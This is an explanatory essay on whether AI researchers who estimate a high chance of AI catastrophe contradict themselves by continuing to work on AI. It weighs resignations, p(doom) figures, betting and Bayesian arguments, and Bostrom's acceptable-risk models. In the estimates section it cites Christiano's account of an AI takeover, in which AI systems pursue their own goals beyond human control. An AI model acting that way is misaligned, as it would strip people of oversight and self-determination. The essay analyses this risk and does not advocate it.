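# How likely must an AI catastrophe be before working on AI contradicts a person's own beliefs?

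## What does it mean to call a person's AI work inconsistent with their estimate of the risk?

Many people who build advanced artificial intelligence (AI) think it could kill everyone, and some put the chance at one in ten or higher. Critics say that anyone who believes this should stop building it. The dispute stayed mostly among researchers until September 2026, when a resignation at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, brought it to the public.

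On September 8 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and gave his reasons on X. He was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* quotes him as saying that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He also wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He called the safety work at the two companies inadequate to the pressure on it but, as The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out, he did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not be making this decision alone.

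Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He did not resign, though he thought Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and was not clearly on track to find one, despite trying its best.

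Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a longer thread in a personal capacity. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, perhaps in the next few years, and that the senior people tend to worry most. He gave no percentage. He said developers carry on partly because of commercial incentives and partly because they believe they are racing others who would be less careful. He added that many of their staff "desperately want to slow down".

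Outsiders, including the computer scientist Cal Newport, were appalled. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport wrote that representatives of an American company were building what they themselves believed to be a weapon of mass destruction, and had declared that they had "no interest in stopping". Neither Hubinger nor Marks had said they had no interest in stopping. That was Newport's interpretation of the fact that they stayed, and Marks had written nearly the opposite about his colleagues.

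Newport does not share the researchers' fear. He doubts that agents built on large language models (the systems behind chatbots) can become superintelligent on their own, though he expects them to do plenty of damage without superintelligence. He is therefore holding the researchers to their estimate of the risk, not his. Anyone can do this, because whether people act on their estimate is a separate question from whether it is correct. Jensen Huang, co-founder of the chipmaker Nvidia, dismisses predictions of near-term extinction as irresponsible and unscientific in CBS News' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI extinction warnings as "doomsday narratives"* (2026), but he could press the charge of inconsistency as hard as someone who expects the worst.

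### What the numbers measure

Researchers call an estimate like Hubinger's a p(doom), which is a person's own probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe means human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. A p(doom) is a degree of confidence, because nobody can calculate a rate from past AI catastrophes. A p(doom) of 10% means only that the person is about as confident of catastrophe as of drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten.

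Some people who give these numbers do so only tentatively. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% seemed a not unreasonable figure and that 1% would be silly, but also that nobody knows how to make a proper estimate, according to 凤凰网科技's *“AI教父”辛顿* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. A month later he told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything but wanted to convey that something extremely serious might really happen, as 字母榜's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reports. A critic can still call a person's work inconsistent with such a vague estimate, provided that every sensible reading of the number is too high to be consistent with doing the work.

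Whether a risk is too high to accept depends partly on how a person makes decisions. One common way is by expected value, the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Suppose a mass vaccination has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 10% chance of killing 5,000 people. Its expected value is 0.9 × 1,000 − 0.1 × 5,000, or 400 lives saved. Someone who goes by expected value alone would approve it, while someone who thinks nobody may take such a chance with other people's lives would refuse, even though they agree on every probability. For AI, with 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction amounts to 800 million expected deaths, not counting the lives that AI might save or the generations that would never be born.

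Several estimates circulated in the autumn of 2026. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* collected figures from Elon Musk and from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, gave two more in November. He gave one on a podcast, which Constantin (2026) summarised in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, and the other in a lecture in Toronto, which Wells (2026) wrote up in *Driverless*.

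| Who, and when | Estimate | Of what | By when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, September 2026 | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years | Axios |
| Hinton, October 2026 | 10–20% | human extinction | in the coming decades | 字母榜 |
| Musk, undated | as high as 20% | "the risk", not spelled out | no date | Axios |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | no date | Axios |
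| Christiano, November 2026 | nearer 10% than 1% | AI takeover | within one year | Constantin |
| Christiano, November 2026 | "something like a coin flip" | AI takeover | within three years, if development goes as fast as possible | Wells |

These people's estimates don't show who is most worried, because they are for different events. Christiano uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursue their own goals and "call the shots", and that a person who tried to stop them would be as helpless as one who tried to stop the US military. He thinks it reasonably likely that many people would die, but even if nobody did, he would regard a takeover as the end of human self-determination. A permanent takeover therefore counts as an existential catastrophe, but Hubinger's 10% is for a different event. Amodei's phrase is even less precise. It might include disasters that leave humanity alive and in charge,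 so his p(doom) in the strict sense could be anything up to 25%.

The period an estimate covers matters as much as the outcome. A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1% a year (1 − 0.9^(1/10) ≈ 0.0105). Christiano's 50% risk over three years, spread the same way, is about 21% a year (1 − 0.5^(1/3) ≈ 0.206). That is roughly double his figure for the coming year, but the two estimates don't contradict each other. The three-year estimate assumes development at full speed, and he also puts the one-year risk at "significantly more than" 10% if developers race ahead without precautions. He also expects much of the three-year risk to fall later in the period. So even one person can have several probabilities, depending on what companies and governments do.

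An estimate can lose its conditions when it is repeated. Fortune gives Hinton's 10–20% as the chance that AI wipes out humanity after superintelligence is developed, whereas the Chinese report of his Guardian interview applies the same range to the coming decades, without that condition. If the condition belongs there, a person who gave superintelligence a 50% chance would have to halve the figure. Estimates can also change with the wording of the question. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent gave a 5% chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome from AI advances, but 10% when the question was specifically about humans losing control of the systems. Losing control is one way AI advances could lead to such an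 outcome, so a single careful forecaster could not put the second figure above the first.

### Four different accusations

Critics who say a researcher's work contradicts her p(doom) may be making different complaints, and each requires different evidence.

A person who works on AI may not believe the risk estimate she gives. Some critics think that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate the danger to raise their valuations and to invite regulation that would favour them, and Coxon was answering this suspicion when he wrote that his warning was no "marketing stunt". If the suspicion is right, her work is consistent enough with her beliefs and conflicts only with what she says. In The Week's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), Coxon described a milder case at OpenAI, where he thought many people "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". They would presumably agree to a figure if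 asked, without having seriously considered what it means. The suspicion is harder to sustain about Coxon, who quit before any of his Anthropic shares had vested, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and about those who had resigned over safety before him, but these are people who left the work.

Or she may believe her estimate but act against her own aims, because she wants humanity to survive, thinks her work makes that less likely, and does it anyway. This is inconsistency in the strictest sense, a clash between means and ends. To prove it, a critic has to know what she wants and what she thinks her work does, and can't infer either from her p(doom). If she cares mainly about money or about seeing AI built, she can have a p(doom) of 50% and work in AI without contradicting herself, however ugly that combination is.

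A critic may also mean that her work breaks a moral principle she holds. Many people believe that nobody may expose strangers to a serious risk of death without their consent. One person replied to the Anthropic posts, "maybe you shouldn't be allowed to gamble with our lives?" Axios offers a way to test whether she holds such a principle. In its example, Boeing's head of safety announces before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing does not know how to make it safe. If she would ground Boeing but keep working at Anthropic, she needs to explain the difference, and she may be able to. Good results alone would not explain it, because a person can break her own rule about consent even if everything turns out well.

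The last complaint is that the work is wrong. This may be true, and it would be the most serious of the four, but it is not a charge of inconsistency, because a person with monstrous values can be perfectly consistent. A researcher's p(doom) also matters less here than it seems to. If her work endangers everyone without justification, so does the same work done by a colleague whose p(doom) is zero, though she is reckless and he is mistaken. Newport's essay shifts from one complaint to another. He uses the researchers' own beliefs against them in the line about weapons of mass destruction, but by the end he is accusing the companies of disregard for public safety, which he could say of people who had never estimated the risk.

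### The critic's argument, step by step

The charge is easier to examine when someone writes it out. Take an engineer at a frontier AI company, meaning a company that builds the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The critic argues:

1. She believes that the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI, by some stated date, is p.
2. If that probability is higher than a threshold t, contributing to the development of AI is wrong.
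3. Her p is higher than t.
4. She contributes to the development of AI.
5. So, if her own estimate is right, her work is wrong.

The argument is valid, but it doesn't yet show that she is inconsistent, because premise 2 might be the critic's opinion and not hers. If she rejects it, the critic has argued at most that her work is wrong. To show that she contradicts herself, the critic must also show that she accepts premise 2 or that her other beliefs commit her to it.

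Premise 2 also needs a value for t, the acceptable-risk threshold, which is the highest probability of catastrophe at which a person or a theory still approves of developing the technology. If her p is 10%, the charge of inconsistency holds at a threshold of 1% but fails at 20%. People seldom name a value. Gibbs (2026) reports in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die* that Christiano, on joining OpenAI's board, said the industry was not on track to bring the risk down to "an acceptable level", but Christiano did not say there what level that would be. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is an exception. His "Faust parameter" is the risk of existential catastrophe he would accept to learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions. Both p and t must concern the same outcome by the same date, so a critic cannot compare Amodei's 25% for things going "really, really badly" with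 a threshold for extinction within ten years.

Hinton said in the Guardian interview that if someone tells you a car has a 10% chance of overturning, you do not get in. Most people would agree, but this comparison does not settle t, because staying out of the car keeps a person safe, while quitting Anthropic does not protect an engineer from an AI catastrophe. She is exposed to that risk either way, as everyone is, and by quitting she only gives up whatever small influence she had over how AI is developed.

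The critic's argument has a gap in premise 2, which combines two claims. The first is that at this level of risk humanity should not be developing the technology, or not this fast. The second is that her job is therefore wrong. A person can accept the claim about humanity and deny the claim about herself. Marks signed an open letter in July 2026 that called for tools to slow AI development deliberately, and he kept working at Anthropic. Coxon described his former colleagues there as people who understand the stakes but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". They deny that the danger of the whole enterprise makes their own part in it wrong. They are not disputing p, and they need not be defending a high t. The Next Web called their situation "not hypocrisy but a trap", which fairly describes how they see it, though people can have bad reasons as well as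 good ones for getting into such a situation.

Coxon challenged this step in his appeal to other researchers. He asked whether they should put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or "take this moment to call for different conditions". Nolan read this as a call to quit, as Coxon had, but the wording could also describe someone who stays and protests.

To show that a person's AI work is inconsistent with her high estimate of the risk, a critic needs a further premise about the work. One obvious candidate is that her work affects the probability or timing of the catastrophe. The other is that she is complicit, meaning that she shares responsibility for a wrong because she contributes to it, even if her contribution changes little. A high estimate of the risk establishes neither premise. The argument from effects can also apply when her estimate is low. If she thinks the risk is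 1% and knowingly does something that doubles it, she bears serious responsibility, although a 1% risk might fall below many people's threshold.

### What kind of work

Premise 4 leaves open what exactly she contributes to. Newport's target is narrower than his title suggests. He wants the companies to stop strengthening one type of system: agents that run for days without supervision and have hacking tools and few limits on what they may do. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could drop these agents with almost no loss of projected revenue. An engineer who improves an ordinary writing assistant might fall outside his complaint.

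The most important distinction in the rest of the debate is between capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful or brings powerful systems sooner, and safety work, which is meant to lower the probability that AI systems cause a catastrophe. Coxon did pretraining, which is capabilities work, while Hubinger and Marks do safety work. Newport mentions that Hubinger heads "Alignment Science" but doesn't distinguish that work from Coxon's. Coxon quit and the other two stayed, but all three may agree about the risk, and even about the principle. A rule against making AI more powerful while the danger is this high would have required Coxon to quit but allowed Marks to stay, since Marks says he works there in the hope of making extinction less likely.

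The charge of inconsistency is easier to make against a capabilities researcher than against a safety researcher. A capabilities researcher who thinks that more powerful AI may kill everyone is helping to make AI more powerful, so she needs a justification, and the higher her estimate of the risk, the stronger it has to be. She might argue that the benefits are worth it, that someone else would do the same work, or that her employer is more careful than its rivals. For a safety researcher, a high estimate is, on its face, a reason to take the job, as a high risk of fire is a reason to become a firefighter. To show that a safety researcher is being inconsistent, a critic has to show that her work has effects she doesn't intend, for instance that it helps her employer sell or defend systems it should not be building. Raising her estimate from 10% to 50% would not show that her work has such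 effects.

Capabilities work and safety work are hard to separate. Nolan reports that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have denied any inherent conflict between capability and safety, because more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time, even if their lapses can do more harm. Both companies also hope that stronger models will work out how to make their successors safe. Marks describes much the same plan, "insofar as there is a plan". Some capabilities work is also safety work if that hope is sound, but otherwise calling it safety work only makes it sound better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argued in September 2026 that making future AI safe will take more powerful AI, and in the same post he called it risky to race towards systems that build their own successors.

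## Does staying in the job show that a person does not believe the estimate?

After the September posts, many people decided that the researchers could not mean what they said. The blogger Goedecke writes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that some thought anyone who really expected AI to kill everyone would be bombing data centres instead of posting about it. A milder version of the argument is that people act on their beliefs and nobody would carry on with work she believed might kill everyone, so a researcher who stays in her job does not believe it.

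### Beliefs as bets

The argument has its origins in the work of the British philosopher Frank Ramsey and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti. *Gillies’ Philosophical Theories of Probability, Chapter 4* (2014), a summary of a textbook chapter, explains that they independently developed the theory that a probability is a person's degree of belief, and that both used betting to measure it. Suppose a ticket pays $100 if it rains tomorrow. If the most a woman would pay for it is $30, her degree of belief in rain is 30%. Ramsey described a degree of belief, roughly, as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it".

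A bet on rain can measure what a person believes because her goal and her options are fixed. She wants the money, the ticket pays only if it rains, and she can either buy it or not. Outside a bet like this, what people do also depends on what they want and what they can do. A man who goes out without an umbrella may expect a dry day, but he may also enjoy the rain or not own an umbrella.

Whether someone stays in a job at an AI company is a particularly poor test of whether they believe their estimate. Suppose an engineer thinks the probability of catastrophe is p if she stays and p − d if she leaves, so that d is the difference her work makes to the risk. Let L be how bad she thinks the catastrophe would be, and V what the job is worth to her in the same units. Staying is worth V − pL to her, and leaving is worth −(p − d)L. She does better by staying if V is greater than dL, which doesn't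 depend on p. An engineer who puts the risk at 50% and one who puts it at 1% will therefore make the same choice if they agree about d, L and V. This assumes that V doesn't depend on p either, which is not quite true, because someone who expects the world to end soon may care less about her career and want more time with her children.

Betting directly on extinction doesn't work either, because nobody who bet on it could collect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* makes the more general point that a bet on an unverifiable event cannot reveal a person's probability for it. A sceptic could instead pay the believer $100 now, and she could repay him with something extra in ten years if they are both still here. If she thinks there is a 10% chance that they won't be, she breaks even by repaying $111 (100 / 0.9), ignoring interest. The extra is only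 about 1% a year, which is less than the ordinary differences in how patient people are with money. So a researcher can sincerely believe in a 10% risk and still pay into a pension.

### How much staying proves

Staying is still some evidence that a person does not believe the estimate, and Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows how much. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer is 50% confident that a researcher believes her own estimate. He thinks that 80% of sincere believers would stay in the job, as would 95% of people who only pretend to believe. If she stays, his confidence should fall to about 46%.

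- If she stays, his confidence becomes (0.5 × 0.80) / (0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95), or about 46%.
- If she leaves, it becomes (0.5 × 0.20) / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.05), or 80%.

Her staying hardly changes his mind, because he expected her to stay whether or not she believed the estimate. Someone who takes her staying as strong evidence that she doesn't believe it must think that few sincere believers would stay. If he expected only 20% of them to stay, his confidence that she believes the estimate would fall to 17%. So the argument depends on how many believers would have a motive or reason to stay, and a critic can't learn that just by observing that people stay.

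### Marketing

One popular explanation is that the warnings are advertising, because a technology that could end the world sounds powerful and so appeals to investors. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reported that it would start marketing them in mid-October at the earliest, about five weeks after Coxon's post. West Coast Stat Views' *Newport is also the guy who suggested that Anthropic deserved the Nobel* (2026), a June blog post, credits Newport with proposing the prize for marketing, which suggests that he once leaned towards this explanation. By September, though, he was treating the belief as real. He guessed that it came from a Silicon Valley ideology in which superintelligence will either heal the world or destroy it, and he thought the companies were acting against their commercial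 interest.

The fear of an AI catastrophe is older than today's AI companies. Goedecke points out that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, has been publishing on the danger since at least 2008. The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's parliament that the concerns go back decades and that it is "demonstrably false" to call them a publicity stunt, according to openparliament.ca, though he allowed that chief executives may sometimes exaggerate. So nobody invented the idea to sell shares in Anthropic, but some people who repeat it today may still be insincere, since a company can take up an old fear because it is useful.

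What executives say when they have something to lose is better evidence. If talk of extinction helped to sell AI, they should talk about it more in public than in private. Axios reported that, according to Coxon, many of them choose words that sound sensible in the press but express fear to colleagues. Sam Altman is a documented example in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, part of If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book that argues for stopping the race to superintelligence. In 2015, the year OpenAI began, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he listed his areas of concern for Congress in 2023, he included privacy and disinformation but not extinction. Coxon's warning also did not obviously help Anthropic's share sale. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science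 advisers, demanded that the sale be paused while Coxon's claims were investigated.

Samin accuses Anthropic of lobbying against regulation and of telling governments little more about existential risk than OpenAI does, while talking about alignment in public. If he is right, one version of the marketing theory is wrong, because Anthropic is not using fear of AI to win regulation. But it would also be odd for a company that believed in the danger to play it down to the officials who could act on it. Either way, Anthropic's lobbying is weak evidence of what Hubinger or Marks believes.

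Researchers without AI shares to sell are a useful comparison. The 2022 AI Impacts survey and an earlier survey of AI researchers both produced a typical answer of 5%. In the earlier survey, this was the median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, against 20% for an extremely good one. These figures are lower than Hubinger's but high enough to show that the fear is not limited to companies with something to sell. Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026) discusses a University College London survey of about 4,000 researchers. Its 3% is the share of researchers who worry, not a probability of catastrophe, and it seems compatible with the earlier figures because a person can put extinction at 5% and worry more about something else. The article itself takes the respondents to mean that other harms are already here, not that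 the danger is unreal. All these surveys cover AI researchers in general, so for the staff of frontier companies there is mainly testimony like Marks's.

### Money, and people who gave it up

Money may well explain why some people stay, but it does not show that they are insincere. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, describes an engineer who thinks that everyone will probably die and that her own job hardly affects the odds, so she may as well take the enormous salary. In the algebra above, her d is close to zero and her V is large. According to the article, this kind of calculation is only a small part of the explanation.

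Giving up money is stronger evidence that a person believes the estimate, because someone who is only pretending has little reason to do it. Coxon told Axios that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity would have vested (become his to keep). Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, took this as a sign that he meant what he said. Coxon still has a stake in the industry through his OpenAI equity, but he can hardly have been trying to raise its value when he accused OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Forlini also complained that Coxon gave no documents or specific examples. Giving up his Anthropic equity does not make up for that, because people also make sacrifices for false beliefs.

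People can also keep quiet for financial reasons. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had imposed agreements under which people who criticised the company after leaving would lose their vested shares. If someone left under those terms and kept quiet, her silence is little evidence of what she believed.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, counts Coxon's departure as at least the fifth notable safety-motivated exit or mass statement since 2023. The people who left gave more varied reasons than "safety-motivated" suggests. Hinton left Google in May 2023 partly because of the risk, but not in protest. He wanted to talk about the dangers without considering the effect on the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly", as DW reported. He was 75 and also thought it was time to retire, according to TechPowerUp (2023).

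A year later OpenAI lost both leaders of the team it had set up to align superintelligence. Jan Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that he had long disagreed with the leadership about priorities (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety*). He told his colleagues he was counting on them to change the culture, and did not ask them to leave with him. His co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, said he was confident that OpenAI would build AI that was "both safe and beneficial". He may have been diplomatic, since he had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman, but ABC News' *OpenAI founder Sutskever sets up new AI company devoted to "safe superintelligence"* shows that he still intended to build the technology. Another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, said he resigned because he had lost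 confidence in the company, according to Fortune (2024).

Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left in February 2026. In a letter printed in *A 'World in Peril'* (Hawley, 2026), he wrote that the world was in peril "not just from AI, or bioweapons" but from many connected crises. He also wrote of constant pressure within the company to set aside what matters most, and he hoped to study poetry.

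Alex Turner's departure from Google DeepMind is only indirect evidence about his p(doom). Williamson (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*, says he left in June over concerns similar to Coxon's. Turner does say that many researchers think they are building something that could kill everyone, and that his job was to work out how to stop it. But in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he says he left because Google had signed a military contract without binding limits on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He had no new job to go to, which shows that he makes sacrifices for his principles.

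The Bayesian example assumed that only 5% of insincere people would leave. But people also leave to retire, to start companies or over other disputes. If 15% of insincere people would leave for such reasons, a departure would raise the observer's confidence to 57%, not 80%.

Turner has a better test of sincerity than whether someone stays in the job. In 2018, senior people at Google pledged not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons. He argues that after the contract they should have explained how staying was consistent with the pledge, explained why they no longer held it, or quit. Outsiders can check whether people keep a pledge because it specifies what they won't do, whereas a p(doom) doesn't commit anyone to particular conduct.

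### Self-deception and weakness of will

Motivated reasoning, the habit of believing what suits us, would normally push an employee's estimate down. The online essay *People will try to make ASI* points out that someone who decides she must stop would have to give up money, prestige and a job she probably enjoys. Motivated reasoning is therefore a poor explanation for why a person who stays would announce a 10% risk of extinction. It could more easily distort her other beliefs, such as the belief that rival companies are more dangerous than hers. Coxon told Axios that there was sometimes "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pushing ahead. A researcher may be honest about the risk while deceiving herself about her reasons for staying.

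A weak-willed person, by contrast, knows what she ought to do and doesn't do it, like a smoker who has no doubt that cigarettes kill. Sharma came close to describing this when he wrote that he had seen in himself how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". To accuse Hubinger or Marks of weakness of will, a critic would need some sign that they think they ought to leave. Marks stays because he hopes to make extinction less likely, which doesn't suggest that he thinks he ought to leave.

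Some people may only half-believe the estimate, as Coxon noticed at OpenAI. *Making Sense of the Death Race* suggests that many executives may do the same, and cites a remark from before OpenAI began that AI will most likely end the world "but in the meantime, there will be great companies". The speaker's apparent calm is a poor guide to what they believe, because people can talk calmly about a danger too large to picture, as they do about nuclear war.

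### Why a sincere believer need not turn to violence

A person can believe their p(doom) without thinking that violence is permissible or effective, so it doesn't follow that true believers would be bombing data centres. Killing people at AI companies would be murder, and an attacker's private estimate of a future risk does not take away the victims' right to live. Even an attacker with a p(doom) of 10% thinks there is a 90% chance that there would have been no catastrophe to prevent.

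Violence would also be useless. As Goedecke says, nobody can bomb every data centre in the world. Other developers would continue working under tighter security, and the people asking for legal limits on AI would lose much of the public support they need. Someone who sincerely wants humanity to survive has good reason to speak out, as Coxon did. Most people who fear nuclear war don't attack weapons factories either, and nobody concludes from this that they aren't afraid.

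### Believing it and having a reason to stay

The remaining explanation is that people believe the estimate and think they have a good reason to stay. Usually the reason is that they think nobody else would act responsibly. Coxon reported this reasoning from Anthropic, and Fortune (2026) attributes it to rival companies as well. Being first might matter so much because, according to Goedecke, many researchers expect the first AI that can substantially improve itself to pull far ahead of all others and then stop anyone else from building a rival. That AI could protect everyone if it shares human values, but everyone may die if it doesn't. A researcher who believes this will work harder the more frightened she is. Goedecke calls these people sincere, although he finds the extinction scenario "too silly to credit".

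This explanation is also the most convenient one for the people who give it, so it needs a harder test than whether they have kept their jobs. If they mean it, they should support limits that would cost their employer money, and they should leave if they come to think their employer is no more careful than its rivals. Marks signed the July letter asking for a slower pace, which meets the first condition, the only one that applies to him so far. Coxon left, and although he told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, he feared that the race would force it to cut corners later. A capabilities researcher who opposes every limit on her employer would find it much harder to show that she stays because she fears a worse developer.

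Some researchers have a reason to build AI even if no rival is building it. They think that an AI powerful enough to end humanity could also save it, and that humanity will not survive in the long run without such an AI. Someone who thinks this can sincerely believe that AI carries a 10% risk of extinction and still want it built.

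## How large a risk could the benefits of advanced AI justify?

Someone who accepts a 10% risk of extinction and still wants AI built must think the benefits are worth it. To see when they could be, set individual careers aside and suppose humanity makes a single decision about whether to build advanced AI. Let x be the probability that building it ends in catastrophe. Let B be the gain from a good outcome and L the loss from a catastrophe, both relative to not building it. By expected value, humanity should build it if (1 − x)B is greater than xL, which is true whenever x is below the acceptable-risk threshold, B / (B + L). The threshold is 50% if the gain and loss are equal, and 1% if the loss is 99 times the gain.

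### A 2% risk for the answers to everything

In *Should GPT exist?* (February 2023), Aaronson introduced the Faust parameter, the highest risk of existential catastrophe a person would accept for everyone to learn whatever answers there are to questions like what preceded the Big Bang and why there is anything at all. Aaronson, who was working with OpenAI at the time, confessed that his own "might be as high as 0.02". If the catastrophe is extinction, a risk of 0.02 means 160 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive. A limit of 0.02 also implies that he thinks the catastrophe would be about 49 times as bad as the answers would be good (0.98 / 0.02).

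The second reader to comment called this inconsistent, arguing that nobody could reasonably put the probability of doom from AI below about 30%. This is the critic's argument with p at about 30% and t at 2%. Anyone who accepts both numbers cannot consistently approve of building AI for the sake of knowledge. But the 30% was the reader's estimate. Aaronson gave none in the post and declined to endorse anyone's detailed scenario for the coming decades. The reader had shown only that, to be consistent, Aaronson needed a p below 2% or some benefit besides knowledge. Aaronson may have had such a benefit in mind, since he also hoped that AI could help with climate change, war and other crises, which his definition leaves out.

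The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström interprets the number more broadly, as the risk at which Aaronson would still let AI development continue. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), he imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse, but wouldn't object if the risk were 10⁻³⁰, so there must be a threshold in between. Häggström declines to name his own threshold but says it is far below the present risk from AI, which he puts at a double-digit percentage.

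He also warns against applying a Faust parameter to each new model separately. If a 2% risk is acceptable for one release, it is presumably acceptable for the next, and for every release by a rival. After 35 releases at 2% each, humanity's chance of survival would be 0.98^35, or about 49%, assuming the risks are independent. If they all depend on, for instance, whether one common training method works, the total risk grows more slowly. But Aaronson's 2% was the total risk he would accept in exchange for all the answers together. To keep the total at 2% over 35 independent releases, each could carry a risk of only about one in 1,700.

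### Counting years of life

People who hope AI will stop them dying set the highest thresholds for acceptable risk. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who spent much of his career warning about existential risk, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that building superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition than Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die fairly soon unless medicine improves enormously.

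His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, and uses five quantities:

- x is the probability that the launch kills everyone at once.
- m0 is the share of people who die each year without superintelligence.
- m1 is the share who die each year after a successful launch.
- q0 and q1 are the quality of a year of life before and after a successful launch.

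If the yearly risk of death stays constant, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk. Without superintelligence, a person can therefore expect q0/m0 quality-adjusted years. With it she can expect q1/m1, but only if the launch succeeds, so on average she gets (1 − x)q1/m1. Launching gives her more if

(1 − x)q1/m1 > q0/m0,

which rearranges to

x < 1 − (q0 m1)/(q1 m0).

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average, so m0 is 1/40. He supposes that superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years and an m1 of 1/1,400. If life becomes longer but no better, the threshold is 1 − 40/1,400, or 97%. If superintelligence gives people only 60 years instead of 40, the threshold falls to 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If those 60 years are also twice as good, it rises to 67%.

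In this model, x is the probability that everyone dies, so it leaves out other kinds of existential catastrophe. If AI took over permanently but let people live for 1,400 years, that would count as a success. Someone who fears a takeover of the kind Christiano describes therefore can't compare her estimate with the 97% until she has decided how bad life under AI rule would be.

In the discussion under the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that the model was meant to show only that launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%, not that such a risk is "acceptable". The paper also says that its analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström suspects that this caveat gives Bostrom deniability while policymakers take the calculation literally. He also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, which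 is a separate question from the size of the benefit.

### Who gains, and who dies

A threshold of 97% assumes that nearly everyone gets the life-extending treatment, which depends on politics as much as on technology. One reader asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires lived to 1,400. Average life expectancy would rise by about four and a half hours, and Bostrom's formula would give a threshold of about one in 78,000.

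The gamble is also better for some people than for others. Suppose superintelligence adds 20 years to every life. Someone with 10 years left should accept a risk of up to 67% (20/30), but a child with 70 years left should accept only up to 22% (20/90). Bostrom agrees that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than people who are comfortable and safe, so he thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour going faster.

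Another reader raised a stronger objection to the 97% figure. Bostrom says in a footnote that x can also stand for the expected share of the population that dies, so the model would justify killing 97% of humanity for certain to let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Almost everyone would find this monstrous, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants, while Bostrom's gamble will probably leave nobody. Bostrom replied that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that some people object to unequal outcomes even when the chances were equal. Both points are fair, but they are moral considerations from outside the model, and if they can rule out the lottery, other such considerations may rule out the gamble.

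A failed launch could also lead to outcomes worse than death. Several readers feared that whoever controlled superintelligence would keep everyone else in permanent servitude. The model excludes such outcomes. Including them would increase L, which would lower the threshold.

### Now, never or later

Humanity can also build superintelligence later, so a risk below the go/no-go threshold can still be foolish to take. A patient might accept an operation with a 30% risk of death if it were her only hope, but not if a better surgeon were arriving next month.

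Bostrom's second model allows for this. Suppose that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed fraction every year. Waiting a year makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die before they can benefit from it. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain in safety is greater than this loss. If r is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the formulas in Bostrom's appendix imply that humanity should launch when the risk has fallen to

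(m0 − m1) / (m0 + r).

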